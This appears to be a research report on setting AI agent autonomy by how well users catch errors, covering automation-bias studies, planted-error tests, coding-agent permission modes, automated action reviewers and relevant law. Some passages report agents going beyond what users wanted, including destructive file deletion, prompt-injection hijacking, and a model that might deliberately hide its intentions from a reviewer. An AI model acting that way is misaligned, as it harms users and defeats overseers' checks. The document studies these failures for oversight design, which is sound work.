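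Other users judge a case correctly but still act on the AI's mistake. In a simulation of breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents sometimes classified an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the AI. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nursing staff, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

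Experts who doubt an agent's output may also need the authority to act on that doubt. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they didn't believe it. Testing only whether these radiologists can tell if an output is right would overstate how many errors they stop.

### Where the relation rises and where it flattens

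The three studies with known errors and three levels of experience can be set side by side.

| Errors caught | Least experienced | Middle | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted code defects fixed (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 17% | 39% | 57% |
| Mammograms rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| False aneurysm alarms rated certainly normal (Kim and colleagues) | 23% | 47% | 63% |

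In every row, the most experienced group is 17 to 21 points ahead of the middle one, but verified success in Claude Code varied by no more than five points between intermediate and expert users. Success seems to level off early, while catching errors keeps improving. This would make sense if a working knowledge of a subject is enough to direct an agent and notice useless results, but spotting subtle mistakes takes deeper knowledge. The bookkeeper might get nearly as much done with the agent as the accountant and still miss the disallowed deduction. A developer who gave both of them the same freedom because success levels off would be relying on checks that the bookkeeper can't make.

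The comparison is rough, because the groups are small and "middle" means a self-rated intermediate programmer in one study and a qualified radiologist in another. Error-catching must also stop improving with expertise at some point. The neuroradiologists could not have resisted the false alarms any better, since the program didn't influence their ratings at all, and the ear professors did no better than senior residents. That point probably depends on how subtle the errors are.

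Some of experts' apparent advantage in catching mistakes may come from caring about the result rather than from expertise. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without the bias tested domain experts on tasks like their real work, whereas five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer.

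The effect of time is less clear. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses worse when they worked alone, but not when they had AI assistance. That help becomes dangerous if the AI is wrong. All three groups of radiologists read the brain scans faster with the program, and the specialists were 23% faster with no visible increase in false alarms. But those sessions were short, and Hunton and colleagues note decades of research showing that people supervise automated systems unreliably over long periods. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

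Experts also have more to check, because their agents take more actions per prompt. Suppose one in 100 actions is wrong and users catch errors at the rates found in the coding experiment. Over 1,000 prompts, a novice's agent makes 50 errors in 5,000 actions, and the novice misses about 42 of them. An expert's agent makes 120 errors in 12,000 actions, and the expert misses about 51. The expert gets far more done, with fewer undetected errors per action but more in total.

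A person's catch rate is roughly the share of errors they look at multiplied by the share of those they recognise. If an accountant would recognise 80% of errors but reads only a quarter of the entries, picked at random, the accountant catches 20%. A bookkeeper who recognises 40% and reads everything catches twice as many. The accountant can also catch 40% by choosing which entries to read, if the chosen quarter contains half of the errors. Experienced Claude Code users may have learned to choose this way when they stopped approving every action, but the records of their interruptions can't show whether they did.

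## Can a system measure how well its user checks?

Even if accountants catch more of an agent's errors than business owners do on average, a developer still has to find out how well a particular user can check the agent's work. The developer could ask the user, look at their qualifications or past use of the agent, infer their expertise from what they write, or plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the user catches.

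| Evidence | What it measures | How a user could game it | Who may get the wrong rating | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Confidence | Claim more skill | Modest experts, confident beginners | A few questions |
| Credentials | Past training, mostly in doing the work | Invent a qualification, if nobody verifies it | Self-taught people, specialists outside their field | Verification |
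| Past use | Activity, such as approvals and time spent | Wait before clicking | Fast experts, occasional users | Little, since logs already exist |
| Conversation | How expert the user's writing seems | Copy expert wording | Second-language speakers, people outside the profession | Privacy |
| Planted errors | Share of known errors caught | Reject everything, or learn what the tests look like | People with few tests, or whose real work differs from the tests | The user's time and trust |

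### What people say about their own ability

A system can easily ask its users how well they check its work, but doctors' ratings of their own skill are often poor evidence of it. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam. Of 20 comparisons, seven found a positive relationship and 13 found little, none or an inverse one. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately. In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine. When an interviewer asked them to explain the terms, their explanations rarely matched their ratings and never exceeded them.

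Judging work done jointly with AI may be harder than judging one's own. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people had to consult ChatGPT on each of 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They answered 13.0 correctly on average but thought they had answered 16.5. The 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and estimated 15.3, while the 22 highest scorers got 16 and estimated 17.7, so the estimates were much closer together than the scores. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which describes the published version of the research, participants overestimated even though they were promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

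Other studies are more encouraging. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people underestimated their scores on a six-question test by between half a question and one question. They also tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the right one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time among people without AI and 70% among people with it, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Periodontal precision*, whose participants mostly came from dentistry, average confidence and diagnostic accuracy correlated at 0.36, so confidence accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy.

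Specific questions seem to gauge a user's ability better than general ones. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* describes laboratory studies by Eva and Regehr in which students predicted their performance on particular questions much more accurately than their overall performance. So an agent may learn more by asking the firm's owner "Are you sure this repayment is an expense?" than "How well do you know accounting?"

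Asking users how thoroughly they checked also helps. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants rate this for each piece of code on a five-point scale. The sixteen people who fixed one planted defect and missed another rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not reliably spend longer or run more tests than people who gave themselves low ones. An agent could use such ratings to notice when a user is checking less carefully than usual, but not to rank that user against others.

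Self-reports become less trustworthy once an agent's permissions depend on them. In *XRIndex*, Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues (2015) found that novices who described themselves as attentive to detail were better at spotting threats in X-ray images of luggage. But applicants for a screening job would have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way. Confidence also differs between groups. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, men reported more confidence in their diagnoses than women, with and without the supposed AI. A system that relied on confidence could therefore give a man's agent more autonomy than an equally accurate woman's.

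The agent can also inflate its user's confidence. When Kaufman and Murali added incomplete explanations to assertions, programmers' confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of five, but their judgements did not improve.

### Credentials and past use

A licence is harder to fake than a confident answer if someone verifies the licence. But it mostly shows that a person once learned to do the work, and evidence is mixed on whether that helps them check it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents with more training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those with less, but only 20 residents took part. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or use of language models predicted how accurately people judged assertions.

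Records of past use are more reliable than people's own accounts of what they do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. However, logs mainly record activity, and people can check work without fixing its defects. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect, yet they fixed the defect in only 28.

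Time is a somewhat better signal. Those participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the difference must be time spent on the fix itself. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study, who didn't have to fix anything, spent 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they recognised as incorrect and 97 seconds on those they accepted. But a developer who rewarded slow approvals would encourage users to leave the screen open, and would underrate specialists who are both quick and accurate.

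### Judging users from what they write

For research, Anthropic used a model to rate users' expertise from transcripts, and an agent could make similar ratings during a conversation. A business owner who asks whether the whole loan repayment is an expense reveals a gap in accounting knowledge that no licence check would find. The agent doesn't need to give the user a separate test, and it can rate the same user differently on different subjects.

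Style can mislead the model, though. Some people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they wrote short prompts when they weren't thinking much, but the researchers point out that a short prompt may also be efficient. A bookkeeper working in a second language may write short, simple sentences about a problem she fully understands. The owner may say "the money I paid back to the bank" where an accountant would say "principal", and mean the same thing. If the model treats fluency or professional vocabulary as evidence of skill, it will underrate both. It will also overrate anyone who pastes in a polished request written by another chatbot. Before any permission depends on such a rating, the developer should compare it with measured catch rates among second-language speakers and people outside the profession.

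Measuring how well a user checks also raises privacy concerns. The system has to analyse conversations that may contain a client's finances or a patient's symptoms, then form a judgement of the user that the user may never see. Monitoring the user's body would be more intrusive, and the evidence that it works is weak. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed whether somebody had caught a defect.

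### What airports have learned from planted threats

A system can measure a user's catch rate directly by planting errors, and airports have used a version of this method for years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. The screener then examines the bag again without the added picture.

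*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Depending on the half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required between 93 and 189 tests per screener, and 0.8 required between 159 and 324. The number of tests required rose as screeners came to catch nearly all the test images, because their scores became too similar to tell apart. In the last half-year, 82% of the screeners had too few tests for a reliability of 0.8. Many were working part time elsewhere or on other equipment.

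Screeners' scores on the projected images predicted how well they caught real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly one and a half times the odds of catching the real item. But scores were higher on the projected images than in the covert tests, so Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of test images to catch 90% of real threats. A developer deciding whether a user's review is worth having needs the actual catch rate, so an overestimate matters even if the tests rank users correctly.

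One reason for the overestimate may be that some test images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. About a third contained a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with threats added to loose items in a tray, and 8% of those with threats added to bags. An agent's planted errors could be just as easy to recognise if a script produced them by, say, adding a round number to an invoice.

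Airport scores also lack a wrongful rejection rate. Screeners reject many ordinary bags for good reasons, such as oversized liquids, and the system doesn't separate these rejections from false alarms. An agent's developer would have a similar problem, because the agent's ordinary work contains real errors too. To measure wrongful rejections, the developer would need some work that a competent person had already confirmed was correct.

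In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI programming tool's suggestions. While 55 students wrote a program, the tool occasionally suggested a line that contradicted their goal, such as one that counted down instead of up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the bad ones, with a correlation of 0.73. This is partly automatic, because anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts every planted error. A student could also avoid all the errors by ignoring every suggestion. Avoiding the errors was only weakly related to writing a working program.

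The students didn't know about the bad suggestions, and the university's ethics board had to approve the deception. Paying customers might reasonably object to an agent that deliberately gives them wrong work. Airport screeners know that the tests exist but not when they will come, and an agent could use the same arrangement if it revealed each planted error afterwards and never carried one out. But Buser and colleagues note that screeners who get used to tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no test was present. The owner might likewise reject a suspicious entry, learn that it wasn't a test, and approve it.

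Test scores can also affect people's jobs. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who miss a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. An employer who could see a bookkeeper's catch rate could likewise use it to discipline the bookkeeper, even though it was intended to control the agent.

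### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a user catches eight of ten planted errors. The obvious estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but a much weaker or stronger user could easily have got the same result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. It narrows slowly as the number of tests grows:

| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
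| 24 of 30 | 61–92% |
| 48 of 60 | 68–89% |
| 200 of 250 | about 75–85% |

For a catch rate c and a margin of error m, the number of planted errors needed is roughly:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ m²

With c at 0.8 and m at 0.1, this gives about 60. Halving the margin m to 0.05 quadruples that to nearly 250.

At the airport's rate of 2.9 tests per 100 images, an owner would have to check about 2,070 entries to see 60 planted errors. At 100 entries a month, that would take almost 21 months. Planting errors in a tenth of the entries would cut the time to six months, but if the agent got 5% of the remaining entries wrong, more than two thirds of the errors the owner saw would be planted.

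Using only the agent's real errors would avoid the deception. But at a 5% error rate, collecting 60 errors would take about 1,200 entries, and a competent person would have to recheck every entry to find the errors the owner missed.

Telling very different users apart takes far fewer tests. If the pass mark were five out of ten, the accountant, with a catch rate of 80%, would fail less than 1% of the time, and the owner, with a catch rate of 10%, would pass about 0.2% of the time. A bookkeeper with a catch rate of 50% would pass 62% of the time, so ten tests can separate the extremes but give little information about people in the middle.

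### Why the result may not carry over

All these calculations assume that the planted errors are representative of the errors the user will meet. But the catch rate can depend as much on how hard an error is to spot as on who is checking. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, only 10% of programmers recognised the incorrect assertion for one function, while 82% recognised it for another. A developer who happened to plant the easier kind would measure a high catch rate for almost any user.

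The owner is good at spotting some kinds of error and bad at others, so the developer would also need a separate catch rate for each kind. Measuring six rates to within ten percentage points each would take about 360 planted errors in total, assuming catch rates of 80%.

The share of errors a user catches in individual ledger entries is weak evidence of how well they review a monthly summary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who sees only a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details.

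Medicine reduces such problems by having several supervisors rate a trainee on many tasks and in many settings. Planted errors remove one reason for using several supervisors, since the developer already knows the right answer and a strict or lenient supervisor can't affect the score. But they don't vary the tasks or settings. A resident moves between wards, clinics and operating theatres, while the owner may do the same accounts at the same desk every month. The developer could invent unfamiliar tasks, but the owner would then have to spend time on work the firm doesn't need.

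Testing can also change the ability it measures. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. One explained that the earlier failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so the drop may be exaggerated. Still, users may lose some of the vigilance that helped them pass if a developer stops testing them once they qualify.

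### Why use the lower bound?

A developer could base permissions on the user's average score or on the lower end of its confidence interval. The choice matters most when there have been few tests. In the accounts example, suppose an error costs $3,000, and the user takes as long as the accountant to review the work and wrongly rejects it at the same rate. The user's review then makes the job worthwhile only if they catch more than about 43% of errors.

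Suppose 1,000 owners each catch only 10% of errors. The developer gives each owner two planted errors and accepts anyone whose average catch rate is above 43%, so catching one of the two is enough. About 190 owners would qualify by luck, and each would lose an average of $54.50 per batch. If the developer instead required the lower bound on the catch rate to be above 43%, none would qualify, because even catching both errors gives a lower bound of only 16%.

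The lower bound is safer because a wrong permission does more harm here than a short delay. It also prevents a lucky start from counting as proof of skill. But it makes competent newcomers wait. Even a user with a perfect record couldn't qualify before catching five errors. After ten tests, a user would need to have caught eight, and about a third of accountants with a true catch rate of 80% would fall short. About 99% of them would qualify after 30 tests, but at the airport's rate, 30 tests would take more than 1,000 checks. An accountant who had to pay the outside reviewer in the meantime would be $15 worse off per batch.

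The developer could shorten the wait by giving licensed accountants a head start, but an equally skilled bookkeeper without a licence would wait longer. An optional test at the beginning would be fairer, because anyone could take it. Thirty planted batches at $5 each would cost the user $150 in time. The result would show how well people check when they know they are being tested, so the developer would still need to plant some unannounced errors later to see how well they check on an ordinary evening.

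The lower bound accounts only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the bound will be too high, however many tests the user takes. In that case, the developer needs planted errors that are as hard to catch as real ones, perhaps copied from mistakes that an outside reviewer found in the agent's real work.

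## How do today's products and laws treat the user's competence?

Anthropic and OpenAI let users of their coding agents decide how much to approve, rather than testing how well those users can check the agent's work. Both companies also offer users a second AI model that can do most of the approving for them.

### Who sets the level

Claude Code's permission modes determine what the agent may do without asking. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described six:

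| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading files; it asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edit files in the project folder and run a few common file commands |
| Plan | Research and write a plan, but normally make no edits until the user approves it |
| Auto | Carry out routine actions, with a second model checking the riskier ones |
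| Don't ask | Use tools approved in advance; the program refuses anything else that would need approval |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no check |

Users can switch between most of these modes during a session. An organisation's administrators can disable the auto and bypass modes, and auto mode also requires a suitable model. None of these conditions concerns the user's skill. Users who turn on bypass mode for the first time must accept responsibility for what the agent does, but they don't have to show that they understand the risk.

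OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines an approval policy with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and networks the agent can reach. OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 lists three common policies. Codex can ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. An organisation can restrict which sandbox settings its staff may choose, as OpenAI does. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described the limits as ones the user controls.

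A sandbox protects careless or inexperienced users as well as it protects experts. If Davidov's agent had had access only to a copy of the desktop, the photographs would have survived whatever he approved. But somebody has to set the limits, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A sandbox also doesn't check the quality of the work done inside it, so it would not have corrected Lovable's inverted login guard.

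### Why developers are replacing the user's approval

Anthropic's main reason for auto mode is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely. In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic also reported that users started a quarter of interactive sessions in bypass mode, which loosens the controls.

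A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are probably harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves an even larger share, about 99%. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, perhaps because they paid more attention to plans, or because they found it easier to recognise an unwanted plan than a dangerous command.

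Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, although testers who got through many prompts may also have been less careful from the start. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic doesn't report results by skill, so the average catch rate of 13.6% could include a minority of experts who caught most of the commands.

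Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may also have been doing different work. The studies of surgeons who chose which operations to leave to residents have the same weakness.

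Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a similar account of why OpenAI built its automated reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They write that people approve commands they don't fully understand "due to lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". The two causes need different remedies. Showing fewer prompts may help a tired expert pay attention again, but a novice who sees only one prompt may still not know whether to approve it.

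A user's ability to check an agent's code can also differ from their ability to check its actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. A developer who gave these users' agents more freedom to act because the users review code well would be wrongly assuming that they check actions just as closely.

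### What the automated checks do

In auto mode, the agent can mostly read files and edit them inside the project folder without review. Riskier actions, such as running commands or sending data elsewhere, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. As Anthropic described it in March, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage reconsiders those flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

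The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second brought this down to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

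In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Davidov's approval would have been a hard case of this kind, since he agreed to delete some files but not the ones he lost. To clear a block in auto mode, a user must now name the action and what makes it dangerous. This is the closest auto mode comes to checking the user's understanding, but a person can name a danger without being able to judge whether to accept it.

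Codex's reviewer considers only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex then finds a safer method for four of those seven and stops to ask the user about the other three. The user therefore answers three questions instead of 720, but those three are likely to be among the hardest. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, regardless of how much the user knows.

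In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of those in which hostile text tried to hijack the agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Both systems look for dangerous actions, which is narrower than judging the agent's work. They could miss an accounts agent booking a loan repayment as an expense, because that mistake doesn't delete or leak anything. Anthropic lets edits inside a project go ahead partly because the user can review them afterwards using version control, a record of every change. That is a reasonable safeguard for a programmer, but it gives little protection to someone who can't read the code. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so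 the firm's owner might lose the chance to explain that the laptop was for a daughter.

Anthropic considers user competence when choosing its default, but only that of the average user. The company set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In March it had acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Experts can follow that advice, but novices need an outside reviewer, and neither auto mode nor Codex's reviewer provides one.

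Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for Claude Code in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor, on every plan. Organisations using its settings for US health privacy law still start in manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on several plans. The published safety figures come only from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about people who use the other apps for work that isn't programming.

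### What EU law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes the overseer's competence a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

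Authority matters for overseers like the radiologists who would have followed up a finding they didn't believe. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires a test. The organisation decides what competence the job needs and who has it, much as a hospital decides who may supervise. An organisation needs a competent overseer to use the system at all, but the Act doesn't adjust the system's autonomy to that person's ability.

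These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Even then, they won't cover most of the users discussed here. Ordinary bookkeeping isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the duties of organisations that use AI don't extend to someone tidying a family computer.

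### What US law expects of a health professional

US law uses the reviewer's competence to decide which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a device. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can be exempt if it meets several conditions, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify, so the exemption depends on the user's profession.

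The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 keeps this condition. It is more lenient than the previous version towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the professional must still be able to examine the reasons for that recommendation. The FDA therefore asks developers to explain the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in a way its intended users can understand.

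This rule assumes that a professional who can see the basis of a recommendation can also judge it. It doesn't require anyone to test whether professionals do so, and the trials of automation bias suggest that many would miss errors. The exemption also covers only advice. Utah plans to let an agent renew prescriptions before any professional has seen the decision, so there would be no recommendation to review beforehand.

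In *From Agents to Governance*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a gap remains between legal demands for oversight and the practical skills clinicians need. They propose observable signs of competence, such as catching an invented reference or a wrong dose in an AI-written draft by checking it against the patient's laboratory results and trusted guidelines. Another is refusing an agent's request for a patient's social history when the agent is only renewing a prescription.

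A hospital could turn both examples into tests with planted errors, which would provide some evidence of its overseers' competence. But the framework still needs validation, and it doesn't specify how much more an agent may do when its overseer passes. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists unclear thresholds for autonomy among the gaps in governing clinical agents.

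### What autonomy certificates would add

The certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues would come from an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, that runs its own tests on the agent. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent acts at a stated level and no higher. The certificate would need renewing if the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new setting, but not if the agent got a new user.

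Such a certificate could show the firm's owner that an agent stops for approval before filing a tax return, but not whether the owner's approval is a useful check. Feng and colleagues suggest that a certificate for an agent that consults its user could support an argument that the agent is safe in some high-stakes settings, though that argument works only if the user gives good advice.

Their proposed method for finding an agent's level shows how that level could depend on the user's ability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives it more and more help, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

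Suppose the required success rate is 98% and the accounts agent gets 95% of batches right alone. If the accountant approves its work, catching 80% of the errors and having them corrected, the rate rises to 99% and the agent passes with its user as an approver. If the owner approves it instead, catching 10% of the errors, the rate reaches only 95.5% and the agent fails at that level. The agent's rating would therefore depend on who helped it during the test, and Feng and colleagues don't specify how competent the standby user should be. If evaluators repeated the test with users of measured ability, the certificate could state the agent's highest level for each kind of user.

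## Which autonomy policies follow, and how can each fail?

A certificate could state an agent's highest autonomy level for each kind of user, but someone would still have to choose a level for each job. A developer could base the level only on the agent, let users earn higher levels, ask users only about their goals, make the work easier to check, or send it to someone who can check it. Each policy works for some jobs and fails on others.

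### Rely on the agent's own reliability

The simplest policy sets autonomy by the risk of the task and the agent's record, whoever the user is, so it needs no tests of users or data about them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests delegating tasks fully where an agent is consistent and safe, and adding human checkpoints where its behaviour is hard to predict.

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested a clinical agent that could apply this policy case by case. The agent made five diagnoses for each of 551 simulated patients, whose details came from real hospital records. If the five diagnoses agreed closely enough, the agent kept the case; otherwise, a doctor would review it. At one agreement threshold, the agent kept 272 cases (49.4%) and got three of them wrong, an accuracy of 98.9%. If it had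 kept every case, it would have got 52 wrong.

With 272 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Repeating the diagnosis can't reveal a mistake the agent makes every time. On a harder set of published case reports, the best accuracy was 89.9%, even though the agent kept only 32% of cases. Each set-up needed its own threshold, accuracy was lower for older patients, and the five runs took about five times as much computing as one.

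The policy also depends on how well the reviewer catches errors in the cases the agent passes on. The agent was wrong in 49 of those 279 cases, or 18%, compared with 9% of all cases. If the reviewer caught 80% of those 49 errors, about 13 of the original 52 would remain, including the three in the cases the agent kept. If the reviewer caught 10%, like the firm's owner, about 47 would remain. The agent could instead refuse every case it was unsure of, but then it would turn away 230 patients whom it had diagnosed correctly.

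### Let users earn higher levels

Users could earn higher levels of agent autonomy by showing that they can check the agent's work, much as trainee doctors earn more independence by showing that they can do their own. This would let a skilled bookkeeper without a licence prove her ability.

Some British firms already test customers before selling them complex investments. *Complex exchange traded products*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that effective tests had high pass marks, questions about realistic scenarios, waiting periods and limits on retakes. Some firms also made customers retake the test periodically.

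A test gives little protection if people can ignore the result. The FCA's *CFD firms fail to meet our expectations on appropriateness assessments* describes firms that let customers override a failed assessment and start trading contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements. According to FinanceFeeds' *UK CFD brokers fail with regard to appropriateness assessments*, a high proportion of customers did so where the warning was easy to override. An agent that unlocked its highest level of autonomy when the user clicked "I understand the risks" would have the same weakness.

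Developers could also make the mistake of rewarding a pass with fewer requests for approval. If the accountant passes and the agent stops asking for approval, the firm no longer benefits from the accountant's skill. In the review model, a higher catch rate makes the user's review more valuable but doesn't make the agent safer without that review. A user who passes should therefore be able to use the agent for riskier jobs while still reviewing its work.

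A small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), supports keeping experts involved. Twenty professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

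### Ask about goals and leave methods to the agent

The owner can't judge how to treat a laptop in the accounts but knows who the laptop was for. Under this policy, the agent asks the owner about the purchase and works out the accounting itself.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for people who want a website but can't write a technical specification. It splits the request into small topics and asks users to choose or rank options, but also lets them answer that they don't care or don't know. It then writes a requirements document, which the researchers scored by the share of the user's intended requirements it met. With GPT-5, the share was 67%, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 55%, compared with 36%. A language model simulated all the users except one real person,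 who worked on ten cases.

Even the best documents missed a third of the requirements. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system can amplify an early misunderstanding, and they don't intend it for safety-critical work.

Methods can also affect goals. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research on AI-generated charts in which models made consequential choices that users had left open and didn't notice. Similarly, a technical choice such as whether to deduct the laptop's whole cost this year or spread it over several years can change the owner's next tax bill. The agent should therefore ask about consequences the owner can judge without knowing the rules, such as whether they would rather save tax now or later. But the owner's answer won't show whether the agent applied the rules correctly, so this policy needs another one to catch mistakes in the method.

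### Make the work easier to check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system splits the task until someone can check each part. An accounting agent could show separately that the books match the bank balance, that every payment has a receipt, and that the loan interest matches the bank's statement. The owner could check the interest by comparing two numbers.

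Automatic tests help the owner most, because they don't rely on the owner's judgement. Suppose an error costs $3,000 and tests block 60% of the wrong batches but none of the right ones. Using the earlier figures, a batch the agent handles alone would then be worth $35 on average, instead of losing $55.

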